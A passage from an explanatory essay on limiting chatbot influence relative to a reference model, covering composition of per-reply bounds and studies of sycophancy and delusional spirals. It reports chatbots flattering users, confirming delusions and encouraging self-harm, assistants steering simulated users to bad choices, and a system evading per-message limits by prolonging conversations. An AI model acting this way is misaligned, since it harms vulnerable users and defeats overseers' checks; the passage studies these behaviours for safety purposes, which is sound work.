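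This drawback is smaller if the system only chooses among a few recommendations, such as the three in the table, and the reference writes the text. If the system never chooses a recommendation more than *c* + 1 times as often as the reference would, no full reply can be more than *c* + 1 times as likely as it would be under the reference. Differences in style no longer matter, but the system can't contribute an explanation that the reference would not write.

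Experiments by He and colleagues illustrate how much a capable model can add when the limit is loose. Their smallest reference model wrote biographies in which only 9% of the factual claims had support in web search results. When they combined it with Llama 3.1 70B, using settings that removed at least 75% of the measurable excess copying, that share rose to 53%. Generating text took only about 1.1 times as long as with the large model alone. But all their settings were far too loose to guard against manipulation, as explained earlier. Under a strict limit, users would mostly get text like the reference model's, so a reference this inaccurate would itself be a hazard.

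A limit can sometimes improve performance. Prinster and colleagues tested their cap on a model that designs token sequences in a task that imitates protein engineering. Without a cap, over 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. Moderate caps slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones. An assistant might benefit similarly if most of its departures from the reference were mistakes.

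### Choosing the reference

The system may do anything the reference does, so the guarantee is only as good as the reference. A static information card is easy to inspect but leaves the system almost nothing to do. Using a capable assistant as the reference allows useful replies, but someone must first establish that the assistant doesn't manipulate people.

Copyright researchers can obtain a safe model by splitting the training data in two and training a model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half has never seen it. This is unlikely to work for manipulation, because a model can learn to flatter or frighten people from patterns that occur throughout its training data, so both models would learn them. Vyas and colleagues also suggest training the safe model on a smaller, carefully vetted dataset, but Cohen reports doubts that enough clean data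 exists to train a large model.

A more practical reference may be the same model before developers trained it on users' ratings. In Williams and colleagues' work, the harmful behaviour arose during that training, so a strict limit relative to the original model would have blocked most of it. OpenAI could similarly have compared its sycophantic GPT-4o update with the version it replaced. This reference guards against new manipulation but leaves any already in the older model. If each release becomes the reference for the next, small permitted increases can accumulate. With *c* = 1, ten releases could make a harmful reply up to 1,024 times as likely as under the first reference, so the reference should stay fixed.

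Cohen describes a legal objection to near access-freeness that also applies here. Someone who copies a work can't defend themselves by arguing that they would otherwise have copied it from another source. Likewise, a developer whose assistant encourages a delusion is not obviously excused just because the reference would have encouraged it too.

The reference therefore needs its own trial with people, which faces all the difficulties described earlier, including the absence of those most at risk. But one large trial can be used to assess many versions of a system. If the reference leads at most 0.1% of some group to a harmful decision after a single reply, any system limited to twice the reference's probabilities leads at most 0.2% of that group to such a decision. Evaluators can also reweight the trial's results, as Prinster and colleagues do, to estimate a new system's average effect before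 anyone uses it. Because the cap keeps every weight at or below *c* + 1, no single participant can dominate the estimate.

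## What happens over many messages and conversations

The procedures for testing and enforcing closeness to a reference apply to one reply at a time, but a person may read thousands of replies from the same assistant. A guarantee can cover each message, each conversation or each user over some period, and a system can satisfy one of these guarantees while violating the others. For example, if each reply may move a user by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a system that always pushes in the same direction can move someone across the entire scale in 20 replies.

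### How small allowances add up

Suppose that no reply may be more than e^ε times as likely with the system as with the reference, whatever came before it. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its replies and of the user's messages. The user's messages cancel out when we compare the system with the reference, because the same person responds to the same text in the same way. A conversation with *k* replies is therefore at most e^(kε) times as likely with the system as with the reference.

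Privacy researchers call this *basic composition* and use it when an agency answers *k* questions about the same data. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (2023) proves that the bound gets no worse when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as it does in a conversation.

The total of *k*ε assumes that every reply uses the full allowance in the same direction. If the limit is two-sided, so that replies can't become much rarer either, some of the differences cancel out. *Advanced composition* takes advantage of this by accepting a small extra allowance δ. For *k* replies that each meet a strict limit of ε, *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the total as

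ε_total = √(2k ln(1/δ)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million. The last column applies the smaller total to a harmful decision that has a 0.1% chance with the reference.

| Replies | Basic total | Advanced total | Highest chance with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.27% |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | Almost 100% |

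After 1,000 replies, neither total gives a meaningful guarantee, because even the smaller one allows a conversation to become over 500 billion times as likely. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) notes that advanced composition also overestimates the total. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the exact total, which is about 19 in this case and still allows a factor of more than 100 million.

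Keeping the total ε at 1 across 1,000 replies requires an ε of 0.001 per reply with basic composition, or about 0.006 with advanced composition. Under the two-sided version of the accept-or-fall-back procedure, the user would then get the system's own reply at most once in 1,000 replies in the first case and about six times in the second, and the reference's reply the rest of the time.

Advanced composition does not help with a one-sided limit. Suppose the reference mentions a medicine's side effects in 9.5% of its replies, and the system never mentions them but otherwise behaves identically. The system is then 1.105 times as likely as the reference to give each of the other replies, which just meets a one-sided limit of ε = 0.1. Over 1,000 replies, a user of the reference is practically certain to read about the side effects, while a user of the system never will. A two-sided limit would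 prevent this because it would require the system to mention them in at least 8.6% of its replies.

A developer could instead give each user a fixed budget. With a total budget of 1, the system could send ten replies at ε = 0.1 and would then have to hand over to the reference permanently. If the budget reset with every conversation, a user who had 500 conversations in a year could accumulate a total of 500, because people carry their beliefs from one conversation to the next.

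A limit per message protects heavy users least, and usage varies widely. OpenAI reported that teenagers used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, while fewer than 2% of them used it for over three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026).

### From harmful conversations to harmed users

Published safety figures usually count messages or conversations, which doesn't show how many people are harmed. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and everyone has 500 conversations a year. If harmful conversations occur independently, the share of users who have at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. If the same people are harmed repeatedly, the share is much smaller. The last column of the table assumes that each harmful conversation moves a user by 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, and that these shifts persist and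 add up.

| Harmful conversations per affected user | Share of users affected | Average influence on the most affected 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (independent) | 39% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 1% | 1 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 0.10 |

Every row has the same rate of harmful conversations. The last figure is low only because the affected users make up a tenth of the tail. All of them have moved across the entire scale, which can happen to some users under any limit on CVaR.

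The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues illustrates the problem because, to protect privacy, it analysed single transcripts from one week in December 2025 without linking those from the same person. Language models rated each conversation, and over 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's. They found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The researchers consider the 0.048% figure a lower bound because people who are harmed may never tell the chatbot.

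At 500 conversations per user per year, a rate of 0.048% would affect about 21% of users if harm occurred independently in each conversation, but only 0.048% if it occurred in every conversation of the same few people. The true share is probably much nearer the second figure, because people differ in what they talk about and how vulnerable they are, so harm is unlikely to be spread evenly across them. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. It was also more common when users seemed vulnerable or emotionally attached to the chatbot.

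OpenAI has published rates for both messages and users, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For psychosis or mania, the rate among users is seven times the rate among messages. If the average user sent 21 messages a week and messages in this category occurred independently, about 0.21% of users would send at least one. The reported 0.07% would mean that these users sent about three such messages each.

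OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates. If the earlier rate of 0.07% still applied, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share of users who show such signs at least once in a year could be from 0.07%, if they were the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they were always different people. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure and that its detection produces false positives. The figures count everyone who shows signs of a crisis, including many who would have had one without ChatGPT.

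In *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) reports that 61% of AI psychosis cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. This suggests that a worst-group bound could usefully name people in a first episode, who may not yet have a diagnosis for evaluators to record.

### What happens in long conversations

Harm can also build up within a conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that in most groups of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting users' view of reality, that potential escalated. Typically, a user sought confirmation of a suspicion, the chatbot confirmed it and the user built on the answer. Conversations in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot were more often stable.

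*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them recruited through a support group. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82 because a minority were very long. Each person's log averaged about 20,600 messages. If half of those were the chatbot's, keeping a user's basic total at 1 would require an ε of about 0.0001 per reply.

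A language model labelled every message using 28 categories, and its labels matched the human majority in 78% of a test sample. Chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they described the user or the user's ideas as having great significance. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

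After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is only a correlation, but if such messages keep people talking, a system under a per-message limit can increase its total allowance by prolonging the conversation.

The study can't show how common these patterns are or whether they caused the harm, because all 19 people reported harm and there were no unharmed users to compare them with. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model, but Moore and colleagues also found flattery and delusions in the GPT-5 conversations.

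Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) varied the length of conversations in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*. They instructed assistants to steer simulated users towards poor choices in eight scenarios, such as whether to report misconduct at work. The simulated users often resisted when an assistant openly contradicted their goals. When assistants could plan ahead, users accepted the bad recommendation in 15% of cases without an extra exchange and in 36% with one. The assistants often used the extra exchange to agree with the user first and raise doubts later. This was a small hackathon project in which language models played the users, so the percentages may not apply to people, but they show how a test of single replies could miss more than half of an effect.

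### How a chatbot can mislead an ideal reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model how agreement can turn a doubt into a firm false belief. Applied to a user who wonders whether a safe medicine is poison, each round of their model has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that the medicine is poison, she says so 70% of the time.
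2. The bot finds two pieces of evidence. Each one has a 60% chance of favouring the truth.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π, the *sycophancy rate*, it chooses whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if that means inventing evidence. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, according to how she thinks the bot chooses its replies.

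A "naive" user assumes the bot is always impartial. Each reply that favours poison therefore multiplies her odds of poison by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each reply that favours safety divides them by 1.5. If she starts out 50% sure the medicine is poison, she becomes 99% sure once she has received 12 more replies favouring poison than safety.

If her current belief in poison is *p*, the chance that the next reply favours poison is

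0.4 × (1 − π) + π × p

With an impartial bot this is always 40%, so she nearly always learns the truth. At π = 0.5 the figure starts at 45% and exceeds 50% once her belief passes 0.60. A little bad luck early on can therefore start a spiral, even though the bot has no aim beyond agreeing with her.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each sycophancy rate and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. They also tested a "factual" bot that never invents evidence but chooses which true piece to report. The next table gives the share of naive users who would eventually reach 99% certainty if conversations had no 100-round limit, calculated from the model's parameters.

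| Bot | Never sycophantic | Half the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | 0.8% | 31% | 50% |
| Reports only true evidence | 0.8% | 6% | 15% |

Chandra and colleagues cite estimates that leading models had sycophancy rates of 50–70% in 2025. In their simulations, either kind of sycophantic bot produced significantly more spirals than an impartial bot, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%.

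The naive user is "ideal" only in how she reasons, because she starts from a false assumption. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated an "informed" user, who knows how a sycophantic bot works and estimates π during the conversation. She spirals much less often than the naive user. With a bot that may invent evidence, her risk is significantly higher than with an impartial bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, then falls because heavy flattery is easy to spot. With a factual bot, her risk keeps rising with π. The factual bot is the more dangerous of the two for her, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

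Her risk is still small. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, a Bayesian whose assumptions are correct and who starts undecided has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. The informed user assumes at the start that every value of π is equally likely, so her risk averaged over those values is at most about 1%, however long the conversation lasts.

A warning about sycophancy would help a perfect reasoner a great deal, but real people may not use it well. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

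### Which limits would stop the spiral

Limits on single replies can miss the spiral. When the bot is sycophantic half the time and may invent evidence, a naive user's average belief in poison is 0.49 after one reply, compared with 0.48 after an impartial reply. This influence of 0.01 is well within a limit of 0.05, yet 31% of users eventually become almost certain of the falsehood.

Measuring change from the user's starting belief would also mislead evaluators. In a long conversation with this bot, the average belief in poison falls from 0.50 to 0.31 because most users move towards the truth. An impartial bot brings that average close to zero, so this bot's average influence is about 0.31. Evaluators could therefore catch it with a limit on average influence if they used the impartial bot as the baseline and randomly assigned each person to one assistant for the whole period.

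A milder sycophant could still pass a limit on average influence. At π = 0.1, about 3.3% of naive users eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with 0.8% for the impartial bot. If we score this outcome as 1 and anything else as 0, the average influence is 0.025. But at least 2.5% of users become that sure only because of the sycophancy, so CVaR at α = 1% is 1, the maximum. An experiment can establish this because the outcome is rare with the impartial bot.

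In this model, a worst-group bound adds nothing to a limit on the average. All users start identical, and chance in the early rounds decides who spirals, so every group that evaluators could name beforehand has the same average. Such a bound is more useful if real spirals mostly affect people with recognisable risk factors.

The cap on information ranks the two bots in the wrong order. A bot that always agrees, inventing evidence as needed, misleads half of its naive users but meets the cap at ε = 0, as did the earlier assistant that always called the medicine poison. The impartial bot meets the cap only if ε is at least 0.41 per reply.

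A limit relative to the impartial bot works if it is strict enough. At ε = 0.01 per reply, a system that always pushed towards poison could eventually make 0.9% of naive users 99% sure of it, compared with 0.8% for the impartial bot. At ε = 0.1 it could mislead 6%. That is far less than the composition bound allows over 100 replies, because the bound has to cover every kind of user and the naive user responds only moderately to each reply. At ε = 0.5, 64% of replies could favour poison, and a system that used the whole allowance would eventually convince every naive user. The factual bot that is sycophantic half the time would pass this limit, since it needs an ε of only 0.36.

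An alternative is to limit how much replies depend on the user's opinion, just as the earlier limit did for the user's traits. Evaluators would change "I think it's poison" to "I think it's safe" and compare the probabilities of the replies. The same factual bot reports evidence for poison 52% of the time after the first message and 28% after the second, a ratio of 1.86, so it would fail at ε = 0.5. This test needs no trusted reference and measures sycophancy, which Chandra and colleagues recommend that developers address directly. Like the limit on targeting, it does not detect harm done equally to everyone, and it could penalise an assistant for correcting a user's particular mistake.
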